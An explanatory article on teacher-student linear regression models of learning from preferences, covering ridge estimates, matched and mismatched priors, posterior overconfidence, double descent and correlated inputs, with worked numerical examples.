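# Teacher-student linear regression models of learning from preferences

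## The model, its terms and its origin

A teacher-student model is a learning problem with a known answer. A fixed rule, the teacher, produces training examples, and a second model, the student, is trained to recover the rule from them. Because researchers choose the rule, they can calculate how far the student ends up from it. In the linear regression version, teacher and student are both weighted sums of the input's features, which makes the model simple enough to solve exactly. Physicists developed the method around 1990 to study small neural networks. Theorists now also use it to study language models and their training on judgements about which answers are better.

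### A rater with four weights

A hypothetical rater scores written answers on four features: factual accuracy, length, courtesy and formatting. Each feature is measured as a deviation from the average answer and scaled to have a variance of one. The rater's weights are 1.6, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, so accuracy raises the score most and length lowers it. One answer has the features (1, 0.5, −1, 2), which means it is more accurate than average, slightly longer, less courteous and more heavily formatted. Its weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.2, and dividing by the square root of the number of features gives 0.6. The rater is not perfectly consistent and writes down 0.7.

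The student is given many such answers with their recorded scores, but never the weights. If it estimates the weights as 1.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, it predicts a score of 0.5 for the same answer, which differs from the rater's true score by 0.1.

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, write the general form as

y = w_T·x/√d + noise.

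Here x is the list of d input features, and the weight vector w_T is the teacher. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The squared length of w_T is set to d, as in the example, where the squares of the four weights add up to 4. A typical weight is then about one in size, and dividing by √d stops the score from growing as features are added. The student is a weight vector w fitted to n examples.

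The input covariance Σ is the matrix of the variance of each feature and the correlations between features. Inputs are isotropic when Σ = S²I, meaning every direction of input space has the same variance S² and no two features are correlated. In the example, S² = 1.

The student also starts with a Gaussian prior over its weights, a normal distribution centred at zero with variance γ² in each direction. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the n examples to give the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The posterior mean is also the weight vector that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training examples plus a penalty of σ²/γ² times the squared length of w. Statisticians call this a ridge penalty, and neural network researchers call it weight decay.

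A flat prior has γ² so large that the penalty vanishes. A matched prior is the distribution that generated the teacher's weights. If those weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance one, the matched prior has γ² = 1. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) singles out the case in which the student has the right prior and the right model of the noise. A random draw from the posterior is then, on average, statistically interchangeable with the true weights, so the spread of the posterior gives the correct size of the student's error. This is usually not true when the prior is wrong.

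The load is α = d/n, the number of input dimensions per training example, so a large α means scarce data. With four features and forty scored answers, α is 0.1. Much of the physics literature uses α for the inverse ratio, n/d, so a large α in those papers means plentiful data.

The generalization error is the expected squared gap between the student's prediction and the teacher's noiseless answer on a new input. For isotropic inputs and a given w, it equals S² times the squared length of w − w_T, divided by d. The student in the example is off by 0.4 on two weights, so its generalization error is (0.16 + 0.16)/4 = 0.08. The rater's slip from 0.6 to 0.7 is not part of this calculation, though such slips are one reason the student's weights are off.

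### Why theorists choose this model

When the raters are human, nobody has the true weights to compare a trained model against. Held-out ratings measure how well the model predicts further ratings, including the raters' mistakes and biases, but not how well it captures what the raters were trying to judge. A teacher-student model avoids this problem because the researcher sets the teacher's true weights.

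In their textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck train a network with twenty inputs and one output to decide which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. The correct weights are powers of two, positive for the first number and negative for the second. There are about a million possible inputs, but a few hundred random examples are enough to make errors rare. Because the correct weights are known, Engel and Van den Broeck can also see how the network learns, which the test error alone would not have revealed. The weights on the leading digits settle first, and correct weights on the first three digits of each number already give the right output for 15/16 of all inputs.

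In many linear cases, theorists can write the generalization error as an explicit function of the load, the noise and the prior, in the limit where d and n grow large together. They can then change one assumption and attribute any difference in the result to that change. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) changes the assumptions about the inputs, allowing features to have arbitrary correlations and teacher and student to use different features. For ridge regression, the resulting formula matched the learning curves measured on a standard set of handwritten digits, where the task was to classify digits as odd or even, although images of digits are not Gaussian. The paper also reports cases in which the predicted and measured curves differ.

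The teacher-student setting assumes that the process behind the data is known, which Zdeborová and Krzakala acknowledge is a weakness. Traditional statistics usually doesn't assume this, and much of the discipline consists of finding a good model of that process. They defend the assumption as a physicist's simplification that permits exact analysis, and suggest letting the teacher withhold some parameters from the student as a first step towards realism. The assumption is less realistic for human preferences, since a person's judgements may not follow any fixed weight vector. Results from the linear model are therefore conditional on its assumptions, and applying them to language models depends on experiments that look for the same behaviour there.

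### From perceptrons to wide networks

The method came from statistical physics, which explains the bulk behaviour of materials from the interactions of many simple parts. In the 1980s physicists applied the same calculations to networks of simplified neurons. An early problem was to work out how many random input-output pairs a network can memorize. Random pairs follow no rule, so a network cannot use them to generalize to new inputs. Later work used a second network of the same kind to supply the outputs, which gave the first network a rule to learn.

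According to Zdeborová and Krzakala, the first network studied in this way was the perceptron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs only whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida's "Three Unfinished Works on the Optimal Storage Capacity of Networks" (1989) is usually credited with introducing the teacher. In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), Györgyi and Tishby trained a perceptron on noisy examples from a "reference perceptron", which was a teacher under another name. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) covered both rules that the student can represent exactly and rules that it cannot.

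The linear case comes from Anders Krogh and John Hertz. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, they cite Gardner and Derrida for the teacher but drop the threshold, so that the output is the weighted sum itself. The student's error then depends only on the difference between its weight vector and the teacher's, and they could follow it through the whole course of training, up to the point where a noiseless teacher becomes fully recoverable. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), they add an independent random error to each training target, which is the noise term in the equation above. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), they report that a student of such a teacher overfits, with its generalization error starting to rise after a certain amount of training.

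Linear regression returned to the centre of the field from about 2018 because of a puzzle about large neural networks. Many of these networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples. They often do well on new inputs, although classical statistics suggested that they would fit the noise in their data and do badly. Linear regression shares part of this behaviour. Its test error can climb to a peak as the number of weights approaches the number of examples, then fall again as the number of weights grows further, a pattern called double descent.

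Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, review the result that very wide neural networks with a particular scaling of their weights behave in training like linear models on fixed features. These features may be complicated functions of the raw input, such as products of words or pixels, as long as training changes only the weights on them. The result covers a limiting case, and most networks in use also change their features as they learn. Atanasov and colleagues present the linear theory as preparation for that harder problem. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) study it within the teacher-student framework in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*. They give the teacher and student a layer of adjustable features each and find that the student's features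 align with the teacher's only when there is enough data.

### How a preference reaches the student

In this setting, a preference is an ordering of answers. The better of two answers has the higher noiseless score under the teacher's weights. The student can receive this ordering in several forms.

The most informative signal is a numerical score for each answer, as in the rater example, and learning from it is ordinary regression. People find it hard to give consistent numbers, so developers of language models more often ask them to compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Suppose a second answer has the features (0, 1, 1, 0), for which the rater's true score is 0. A comparison with the first answer shows the student which of the two was preferred this time, but not the margin of 0.6.

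The usual assumption about such verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability of preferring answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The gap of 0.6 gives 0.65, so the worse answer still wins about a third of the time, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The verdict's randomness replaces the noise term in the regression equation. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities.

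A third route uses a judge, a scorer with its own weight vector w_R that ranks several answers sampled from the student. In Halder and Pehlevan's model, the judge is used after training, when the student answers new inputs. The reward is −(y − w_R·x/√d)², which is highest for the sampled answer closest to the judge's own prediction. The weights w_R may differ from w_T, just as a language model that grades answers may grade some of them wrongly. Finally, the student can train on another model's outputs. The teacher is then a trained model, and any errors it has become part of the rule that the student is trained to recover.

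The symbols x and y mean different things in these cases. When the signal is a score or a comparison, x describes an answer and y is its reward. When a judge selects the outputs or another model supplies them, x describes the question and y is the answer.

To train a language model on preferences, developers typically collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people or another model mark the better answer in each pair. They then fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to these marks. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the language model as it was when this training began. Some methods instead fit the language model directly to the marked pairs.

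### The assumptions

The standard linear model rests on six assumptions.

1. The teacher is linear. Its noiseless answer is w_T·x/√d, and the student has the same form, so some setting of the student's weights is exactly right. This excludes a rater for whom courtesy counts only if the answer is accurate.
2. The features are fixed. Training changes the weights on the features and never the features themselves.
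3. The inputs are Gaussian. Each x is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero.
4. The variances are equal. The input covariance is Σ = S²I, so accuracy varies as much as length does, and longer answers are no more heavily formatted than short ones.
5. The prior is Gaussian. The student's weights start from a normal distribution centred at zero, with the same variance γ² in every direction.
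6. The noise is independent. Each recorded score has its own random error, with mean zero and variance σ², unrelated to the input and to the other errors. A rater who regularly overrates long answers violates this assumption, because that error is a bias and does not average out.

The assumptions of equal variances and a Gaussian prior affect the results more than they seem to. With equal variances, the prediction error depends only on the length of w − w_T, so a mistake of 0.4 in the weight on courtesy increases it exactly as much as a mistake of 0.4 in the weight on accuracy. If courtesy hardly varied from answer to answer, the mistake in its weight would add almost no prediction error, and the training data would contain little evidence for correcting it.

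The prior matters most when there are fewer examples than features. Many weight vectors then fit the training data equally well, and Krogh and Hertz point out that the data contain no information for choosing among them. Even a very small ridge penalty selects the shortest of these vectors. In directions that the examples do not span, the student's predictions on new inputs come entirely from its prior.

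## The exact solution with equal-variance inputs, and what the prior does to it

When the inputs have equal variances, the student's generalization error depends on the input variance S², the noise variance σ², the prior variance γ² and the load α. This error is the sum of a part due to the prior and a part due to the noise. The student's posterior variance also has a short formula, and it equals the expected error if the student's assumptions are right. A student is overconfident when its actual error is larger than its posterior variance.

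### The posterior mean as a ridge estimate

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each weight vector w by the probability of the recorded scores under w. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the logarithm of this product is, up to a constant,

−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ/√d)² − (1/2γ²)|w|²,

where the sum runs over the n examples. The expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself a normal distribution, and its mean is the w at which the expression is highest. Multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for that w into the ridge problem of the previous section, with a penalty of σ²/γ² on the squared length. Setting the derivative to zero gives

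w = (Σ̂ + R̂I)⁻¹ (√d/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with R̂ = (σ²/γ²)α.

Here Σ̂ is the sample covariance, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training examples. The ridge R̂ is large when the scores are noisy, the prior is narrow, or data are scarce. It depends on the load because more examples add evidence from the scores without changing the prior.

The worked example in this section has S² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and α = 0.5, so there are two examples per feature. If the student's prior is matched, γ² = 1 and R̂ = 0.125.

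### Why a finite sample strengthens the ridge

If the sample covariance were exactly S²I, the student would recover each teacher weight multiplied by S²/(S² + R̂), which is 0.89 here, plus some noise. But in a finite sample the variance differs across directions, ranging from about 0.09 to 2.9 when there are two examples per feature and the true variance is one in every direction. The ridge shrinks the weights most in directions with low sample variance, and this extra shrinkage is larger than the decrease in shrinkage in directions with high sample variance. On average, the weights shrink as if the sample covariance were exact and the ridge were a larger number, R.

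The size of R follows from looking at one weight at a time. Each recorded score contains the contribution of that weight, the rater's noise and the contributions of the other d − 1 weights. The student can subtract its estimates of the other contributions, but those estimates are uncertain. The uncertainty left over has variance V, the posterior variance of the student's prediction. For the purpose of estimating one weight, the noise variance is therefore σ² + V, and the ridge becomes

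R = α(σ² + V)/γ².

With this ridge, the posterior variance of a single weight is a fraction R/(S² + R) of its prior variance. Averaged over inputs, the variance of the prediction is then

V = γ²S²R/(S² + R).

Substituting this into the previous line gives R = R̂ + αS²R/(S² + R), or

R̂ = R(1 − αS²/(S² + R)).

This is a quadratic equation for R, and its positive solution is

R = ½[b + √(b² + 4R̂S²)], with b = R̂ − (1 − α)S².

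In the example, b = −0.375 and R ≈ 0.213. The finite sample raises the ridge by about 70 per cent from 0.125, and the student now recovers 82 per cent of each weight on average.

Atanasov and colleagues derive R from random matrix theory and call it the renormalized ridge, after the physics term for a parameter whose effective value changes once fluctuations are averaged out. The one-weight-at-a-time argument is called the cavity method in physics and leave-one-out in statistics. Barbier, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a rigorous version of it as their main tool in *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch*, which studies students whose assumptions about the teacher or the noise are wrong.

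### The generalization error

The same argument gives the generalization error, E. V measured the student's uncertainty about the other weights. The student's actual errors in those weights, of size E, also disturb its estimate of each weight. That estimate is then S²/(S² + R) times the sum of the true weight and a disturbance of variance α(σ² + E)/S².

The estimate is wrong for two reasons: it omits a fraction R/(S² + R) of the true weight, and it includes part of the disturbance. The teacher's squared weights average one, because its squared length is d. Squaring both contributions, averaging over the weights and multiplying by S² gives

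E = S²R²/(S² + R)² + g(σ² + E), with g = αS⁴/(S² + R)².

Since E appears on both sides, mistakes in some weights cause mistakes in others. The quantity g measures the strength of this feedback. Solving for E gives

E = [S²R²/(S² + R)² + σ²g]/(1 − g).

The term with R² in the numerator is the shrinkage part of the error, which comes from the prior's pull towards zero. The term with σ² is the noise part. In the example, g is 0.34, the shrinkage part is 0.047 and the noise part is 0.129, so the generalization error is 0.175.

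Atanasov and colleagues point out that these parts differ from the bias and variance of statistics textbooks. The textbook squared bias is S²R²/(S² + R)², without the division by 1 − g, and equals 0.031 here. The other 0.145 is variance, which depends on the particular examples and noise the student received. Averaging the weights of many students trained on independent data sets would remove the variance and leave the bias.

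Halder and Pehlevan restrict their main result to low noise and drop the noise term from the student's average prediction. At the values used here, dropping this term would leave out most of the error. It makes little difference in most of their simulations, which have a thousand or more examples per feature.

The formula is exact in the limit where d and n go to infinity with a fixed ratio. Krogh and Hertz studied this limit in 1992. Atanasov and colleagues also credit later work by Dicker (2016), Dobriban and Wager (2018) and Hastie and colleagues (2022), and their simulations agree closely with the formula. The formula is also a good approximation for small problems with enough data. With a flat prior and Gaussian inputs, the exact error for finite n and d is σ²d/(n − d − 1). For the rater with four features, forty scored answers and a noise variance of 0.25, the exact error is 0.0286,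 and the limiting formula gives 0.0278.

### Matched, flat and narrow priors

A flat prior sets R̂ to zero. With more examples than features, R is also zero, the shrinkage part of the error vanishes, and g equals α. The error is then σ²α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 at two examples per feature. The matched prior shrinks every weight towards a value that is usually wrong, which adds 0.047 of shrinkage error but removes 0.121 of noise error. Its total error is 0.175, 30 per cent lower than the flat prior's.

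If the teacher's weights are drawn from the prior, the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate, so no other ridge does better on average. For equal-variance inputs, the error depends on the teacher only through its length, so the ridge that is best on average is also best for each teacher of squared length d.

A narrow prior with γ² = 0.1 implies a typical weight size of about 0.3, when the true size is about one. The ridge R̂ rises to 1.25 and R to 1.55. The student recovers 39 per cent of each weight on average, and its error is 0.42. Nearly all of this error comes from shrinkage, because the noise part has fallen to 0.02.

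The table gives the error at other loads, calculated from the same formula with S² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The last column is the posterior variance of the student with the narrow prior.

| Examples per feature (n/d) | Error, matched prior | Error, flat prior | Error, narrow prior | Posterior variance, narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
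| 2 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.061 |
| 1.11 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 0.60 | 0.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.087 |

With ten examples per feature, the matched prior gives an error only 3 per cent lower than the flat prior does. With 1.11 examples per feature (α = 0.9), its error is 84 per cent lower. At this load, the flat prior's error is above one, which is the error of a student that always predicts zero. Even the narrow prior, whose variance is ten times too small, does much better than the flat one.

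### The error peak near n = d

The flat prior's error of 2.25 lies on the slope of the double descent peak. As n falls towards d, α approaches one and σ²α/(1 − α) grows without limit. The student has just enough examples to determine every weight, but the sampled inputs hardly vary along some directions. At α = 0.9 the smallest sample variance is about 0.003, compared with a true variance of one. To estimate the weight in such a direction, the student divides a small, noisy quantity by a very small number, which greatly magnifies the noise. In the formula, g is 0.9 and 1/(1 − g) is 10.

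With fewer examples than features, R does not vanish with R̂. It settles at S²(α − 1), so the student behaves as if it had a ridge although nobody has imposed one. The error becomes

E = S²(1 − n/d) + σ²(n/d)/(1 − n/d).

In *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model*, Bodin and Macris (2022) track the student's error throughout training. For a student trained to convergence without a ridge penalty, they recover these formulas on both sides of n = d, in agreement with Hastie and colleagues. Their test error also includes the noise in the new score, so it is larger by σ².

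In the earlier account of double descent, the number of weights varied, but here the number of features d is fixed and the number of examples n grows. With σ² = 0.25 and almost no ridge, the error falls from 1 with no data to 0.75 at n = d/2, rises without limit as n approaches d, and then falls again. It returns to 0.75 only at about n = 1.33d, so a student with any number of examples between those two points does worse than it did with d/2. Nakkiran's 2019 paper *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* describes this effect.

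A matched prior removes the peak. At α = 0.9 its R̂ is 0.225 and R is 0.54, far larger than the smallest sample variances. The student therefore shrinks the badly sampled directions strongly instead of magnifying their noise. This reduces g from 0.9 to 0.38 and 1/(1 − g) from 10 to 1.6. The matched prior's error also never rises with more data, because the student could ignore the extra examples, and its posterior mean is at least as good as any estimate that does so.

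The ridge can flatten most of the peak without being exactly right. A prior with γ² = 10, which is too wide by a factor of ten, still lowers the error at α = 0.9 from 2.25 to 0.69. The best value of R̂ is ασ² for a teacher of squared length d, so R̂ should grow as data become scarcer.

Practitioners don't know the teacher's length or the noise level, but they can still choose the ridge by generalized cross-validation. Atanasov and colleagues connect this long-established method to the renormalized ridge. The student's mean squared error on the training scores is (R̂/R)² times its expected squared error on new scores, noise included. Practitioners can estimate R from the training inputs alone, then divide the training error by (R̂/R)² to estimate the test error without held-out data. They pick the ridge with the lowest estimate.

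Something similar holds for at least one kind of nonlinear student. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues vary the weight decay in their networks that have a layer of adjustable features, and find the strength at which the error is close to the lowest possible.

### When the posterior variance is too small

At two examples per feature, the student with the narrow prior has an error of 0.42 but a posterior variance of only 0.061, so its typical mistake is about 2.6 times as large as its posterior implies. For the student with the matched prior, error and posterior variance are both 0.175.

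A general formula for the gap requires separate symbols for the true noise variance, σ², and the value the student assumes, σ_s². The student uses σ_s² to set its ridge, so R̂ = (σ_s²/γ²)α. If the teacher's weights really had variance γ² and the noise really had variance σ_s², the student would be matched, and V would equal its error. Subtracting that imagined error from the actual one gives

E − V = [(1 − γ²)S²R²/(S² + R)² + (σ² − σ_s²)g]/(1 − g).

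Both terms vanish when the prior variance and the noise level are correct. With the right noise level, a prior that is too narrow makes the student overconfident, and a prior that is too wide makes it underconfident. A prior that is too wide does much less harm. At two examples per feature, the prior with γ² = 10 gives an error of 0.229 and a posterior variance of 0.238, so the student is only slightly underconfident.

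Error and posterior variance agree when the student's assumptions match the teacher, but they can also agree without a match. A student with a flat prior, the right noise level and more examples than features has the correct posterior variance, because R is zero and the first term disappears, though its predictions are worse than they could be. The effects of two wrong assumptions can also cancel, such as a prior that is too narrow and an assumed noise level that is too high.

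Multiplying the prior variance and the assumed noise variance by the same factor leaves R̂ and every prediction unchanged, but multiplies the posterior variance by that factor. The student with γ² = 0.1 and the correct noise variance of 0.25 therefore makes the same predictions as one with γ² = 1 and an assumed noise variance of 2.5. Both have an error of 0.42. The first student's posterior variance is 0.061, so it is overconfident, while the second's is 0.61, so it is underconfident.

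Barbier and colleagues report this invariance as surprising. In their version, the posterior mean does as well as ridge regression at any "temperature", a parameter that widens or narrows the posterior. They attribute this to the equal variances of the inputs. However, with squared error and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a normal distribution, so its mean and peak coincide whatever the covariance of the inputs. The equivalence may be less obvious for the other noise models their theorem covers.

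The posterior covariance of the weights, σ_s²α(Σ̂ + R̂I)⁻¹, depends on the training inputs but not on the recorded scores. A student with a narrow prior will therefore have the same small posterior uncertainty even if every score is far from its prior prediction. For the scores to affect that uncertainty, the student would have to treat γ² or σ_s² as unknown and estimate them too.

The training data nevertheless contain evidence of a mismatch. In the narrow-prior example, the mean squared training error is about 0.43. Generalized cross-validation uses this to estimate a squared error of 0.67 on new scores, which equals the true error of 0.42 plus the noise variance of 0.25. The student's posterior predicts only 0.31 for the same quantity.

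### Wrong width, wrong centre, wrong shape

The priors compared so far differ only in width. The right width depends on the teacher's average squared weight, which is one here by definition. The wrong width changes the ridge, which affects both the predictions and the posterior variance.

A prior can also have the wrong centre. Suppose that it is centred at some weight vector w₀ instead of zero. The student can subtract the predictions of w₀ from the recorded scores and learn the difference w_T − w₀ with a prior centred at zero. The error formula stays the same except that its shrinkage term is multiplied by

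D = |w_T − w₀|²/d,

the average squared distance per weight between the teacher and the centre. A centre at zero gives D = 1.

A student with γ² = 0.25 and two examples per feature has a prior that places each of the teacher's weights within about 0.5 of the centre, w₀. If w₀ is half of w_T, the prior is correct about this distance. D is 0.25, and the error is 0.104, well below the 0.175 that the best prior centred at zero gives. If w₀ is instead minus half of w_T, D is 2.25 and the error is 0.52. The posterior variance is 0.104 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the centre.

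A good centre for the prior usually comes from earlier training. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, cite Bayesian models by Ingrosso and colleagues and by Shan and colleagues that keep a network's weights on a new task close to those it learned on an old one. Preference training uses the reference model in a similar way.

The shape of the prior can be wrong even when its width and centre are right. If four of a teacher's hundred weights are 5 and the rest are zero, its squared length is 100, the same as that of a teacher whose hundred weights are all 1 or −1. A Gaussian with variance one describes neither teacher well. Barbier and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many features, the error of a student with a Gaussian prior depends on the teacher only through its average squared weight. The formula gives an error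 of 0.175 for both teachers at two examples per feature, and the posterior variance is the same.

Even when the posterior variance is correct, a student whose prior has the wrong shape can learn less than the data allow. The shrinkage error for the first teacher falls entirely on its four large weights, each of which the student underestimates by about 0.9 on average. A student whose prior favored mostly zero weights could concentrate on finding the few nonzero ones, and would typically need fewer examples. A Gaussian prior cannot express the assumption that most weights are zero.

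The proof assumes equal-variance inputs. If the features had different variances, the error would also depend on which features carry the large weights.

### When data overwhelm the prior

The prior matters less as the number of examples per feature grows. With many examples per feature, R is close to R̂, which falls as 1/n. The shrinkage part of the error depends on the square of R and so falls as 1/n², while the noise part falls only as 1/n. For a student with the right noise level and a prior centred at zero, the two parts are about equal when α = γ⁴S²/σ². For the narrow prior in the example, this is at about 25 examples per feature. At a hundred examples per feature, the error is 0.0030 with the narrow prior and 0.0025 with the matched prior.

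Halder and Pehlevan's simulations include a more extreme case. The student's prior often has a standard deviation of 0.001, while the teacher's weights are drawn with a standard deviation of 2. The simulations use ten features, usually 10,000 examples, and a noise variance of 10⁻⁸. By the formula above, the student's error is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly forty times its posterior variance, so the student is badly overconfident about the teacher's answer. This overconfidence hardly matters for predicting new scores, because the error is only 4 per cent of the noise variance.

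With fewer examples than features, better data cannot make up for a poor prior. Suppose that the scores contain no noise at all and the prior is flat. The error is then

E = S²(1 − n/d),

which falls in a straight line from S² with no examples to zero at n = d. The n training inputs span n of the d directions of input space. In those directions the student recovers the teacher exactly. In the others it has no evidence and leaves its weights at zero, the centre of the prior. Since the spanned directions are random, they contain on average a fraction n/d of the teacher's squared length.

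Any prior of finite width centred at zero gives the same predictions here, because without noise R̂ is zero for every γ². The width still sets the posterior variance, which is γ²S²(1 − n/d). With γ² = 0.1 and half as many examples as features, the student has an error of 0.5 and a posterior variance of 0.05. It fits those examples perfectly, and that fit gives no information about the directions they don't span. The student could learn the scale of the teacher's weights from the spanned directions, but applying it to the other directions means assuming that the weights there are of similar size.

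Only a better prior can bring the error below the line. Moving the prior's centre closer to the teacher multiplies the error by D. Widening the prior in directions where the teacher is likely to have large weights can also bring the error below the line. Lauditi and colleagues analyse a case of this in linear networks that train first on a source task with its own teacher, then on a new task. With unlimited source data, the features the networks learn from the source task have the same effect on the new task as a prior with extra variance χ along the source teacher's weight vector.

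For n/d = 0.5, S² = 1 and χ = 4, their formula gives an error of 0.056 when the source and new teachers point in the same direction, compared with 0.5 on the straight line. The error is 0.39 if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if they are at right angles. A source task with unlimited data therefore never does harm in this model. When source data are limited, the learned features also reflect chance patterns in the source sample, and Lauditi and colleagues find that the student can do worse than one that starts from scratch.

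## Inputs with unequal variances

When inputs have equal variance in every direction, the student learns all directions equally well, and its error depends on the length of the teacher's weight vector but not its direction. When inputs vary more in some directions than others, the student learns the high-variance directions first, and its error also depends on whether the teacher's weight vector lies along them.

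Even when all features have the same variance, correlations between them make the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. For example, longer answers are usually more heavily formatted. Suppose length and formatting each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance is then 1.8 along the direction from short, plain answers to long, formatted ones, but only 0.2 along the direction from short, formatted answers to long, plain ones. Every d × d covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions like these, called eigenvectors. The inputs' components along them are uncorrelated, and the variance along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ.

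### The general equation

The one-weight-at-a-time argument of the previous section still works if it runs over these directions instead of the original features. The rater's noise and the uncertainty about the other weights disturb every direction alike, so a single ridge R serves for all of them, and R = α(σ² + V)/γ² as before. In a direction with variance λ, the student recovers on average a fraction λ/(λ + R) of the teacher's weight. Its posterior variance there is the remaining fraction, R/(λ + R), of its prior variance. Adding up this uncertainty over all directions gives V, and substituting V into the equation for R gives

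R̂ = R(1 − (α/d) Tr[Σ(Σ + R)⁻¹]).

Bodin and Macris derive an equivalent equation from random matrix theory. The trace is the sum of the recovered fractions λ/(λ + R). If there is no ridge and there are fewer examples than features, the bracket must be zero. Since α/d is 1/n, the recovered fractions then add up to n, or one unit per example. The student recovers n/d of every weight when the variances are equal, but most of the recovery is in the high-variance directions when they are unequal.

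The generalization error has the same structure as before, with sums over directions:

E = [(1/d) Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ²R²/(λᵢ + R)² + σ²g]/(1 − g), with g = (α/d) Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + R)².

Here wᵢ is the teacher's weight along direction i. With equal variances, the first sum depends only on the total of the squared weights. With unequal variances, each squared weight has its own multiplier, so the sum also depends on the teacher's direction.

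### Strong and weak directions

Suppose that all d features come in pairs like length and formatting, so half of the directions have variance 1.8 and half have 0.2. There is no noise, the prior is flat, and n = d/2. The ridge is R = 0.6, because the recovered fractions are then 1.8/2.4 = 0.75 in the strong directions and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the weak ones, which average to n/d = 0.5. The feedback g is 0.625. If the teacher's squared weights have the same average in strong and weak directions, the first sum is 0.1125 and the error is 0.1125/0.375 = 0.30, compared with 0.50 for equal variances.

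Although the error is lower, the student's weights are systematically wrong. If a teacher gives length a weight of one and ignores formatting, the student's average weights are 0.5 for length and 0.25 for formatting. This happens because the student has learned much more about the direction in which the two features increase together than about the difference between them. With equal variances, the average weight on formatting would be zero.

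A teacher that rewards both features equally in every pair, such as length and formatting, uses only strong directions. Its scores have a variance of 1.8, and the student's error is 17 per cent of that. A teacher that rewards one feature in each pair and penalizes the other by the same amount uses only weak directions. Its scores have a variance of 0.2, and the student's error is 150 per cent of that, so a student that always predicted zero would do better. The error is 0.30 in both cases only because the two groups are equally large and n = d/2. The table gives the error as a percentage of the variance of the teacher's scores at three amounts of data.

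| Examples per feature (n/d) | Equal variances, any teacher | Unequal, teacher uses all directions | Unequal, strong directions only | Unequal, weak directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 136% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 17% | 150% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 11% | 3% | 86% |

More than half of the error in the 150 per cent case lies in the strong directions, to which the teacher gives no weight. The scores contain no noise, but their dependence on the weak directions acts like noise when the student fits the strong ones. The error peaks at about 153 per cent just before n reaches d/2, the number of strong directions. This is a small double descent peak within the learning curve. Bodin and Macris show that a suitable choice of variances can produce any number of such descents.

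The student's bias toward strong directions comes from its prior. With fewer examples than features, even a flat prior selects the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and a given change in the score requires a smaller weight in a direction along which the inputs vary more. A prior with the same variance for every weight therefore implies that nine tenths of the variance of the scores comes from the strong directions. The strong-direction teacher nearly matches this assumption, while the weak-direction teacher contradicts it.

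The posterior variance reflects the same assumption. With one example for every four features and a prior variance of one, the posterior variance is 0.61 for every teacher. The actual error is 0.61 for the teacher that uses all directions, 0.95 for the strong-direction teacher and 0.27 for the weak-direction teacher. All three teachers have a squared length of d, so if the inputs had equal variances, the posterior variance would match the actual error for each.

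### When alignment increases the error

Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, study a student with no ridge when one direction, called a spike, has variance 1 + s and every other direction has variance one. They find that, for α above one, turning a teacher of fixed length towards the spike lowers the student's error only if s > α(α − 2). With ten features per example (α = 10), s = 10 and a noiseless teacher, the error is 2.48 when the teacher is aligned with the spike and 0.90 when it is at right angles to it. If s grows in proportion to α, the error with an aligned teacher grows without limit, which they call catastrophic overfitting.

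This seems to contradict the example above, but Li and Sonthalia measure the error in absolute terms. Turning the teacher towards the spike also increases the variance of its scores, from 1 to 11 in this case. As a share of that variance, the error falls from 90 per cent to 22.5 per cent. In general, their formula gives the aligned teacher a relative error of

(1 − 1/α)/(1 + s/α)²,

which always falls as the spike grows. The absolute error matters if someone will use the predicted scores as they are. For ranking answers, the relative error is the more useful measure, and by that measure alignment with a strong direction always helps in this noiseless model.

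Li and Sonthalia also consider a teacher that weights the spike differently from the background variation along the same direction. The student's input contains only the sum of the two, so no single weight along that direction can match the teacher exactly. The student's error can then show a double descent peak even without noise, if the teacher has some weight along the spike.

### Teachers and students with different features

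So far the teacher and student have used the same features. In the Gaussian covariate model of Loureiro and colleagues, the teacher scores one feature vector and the student receives another. The two vectors are jointly Gaussian, with one covariance matrix for the teacher's features, a second for the student's, and a third matrix for the correlations between them.

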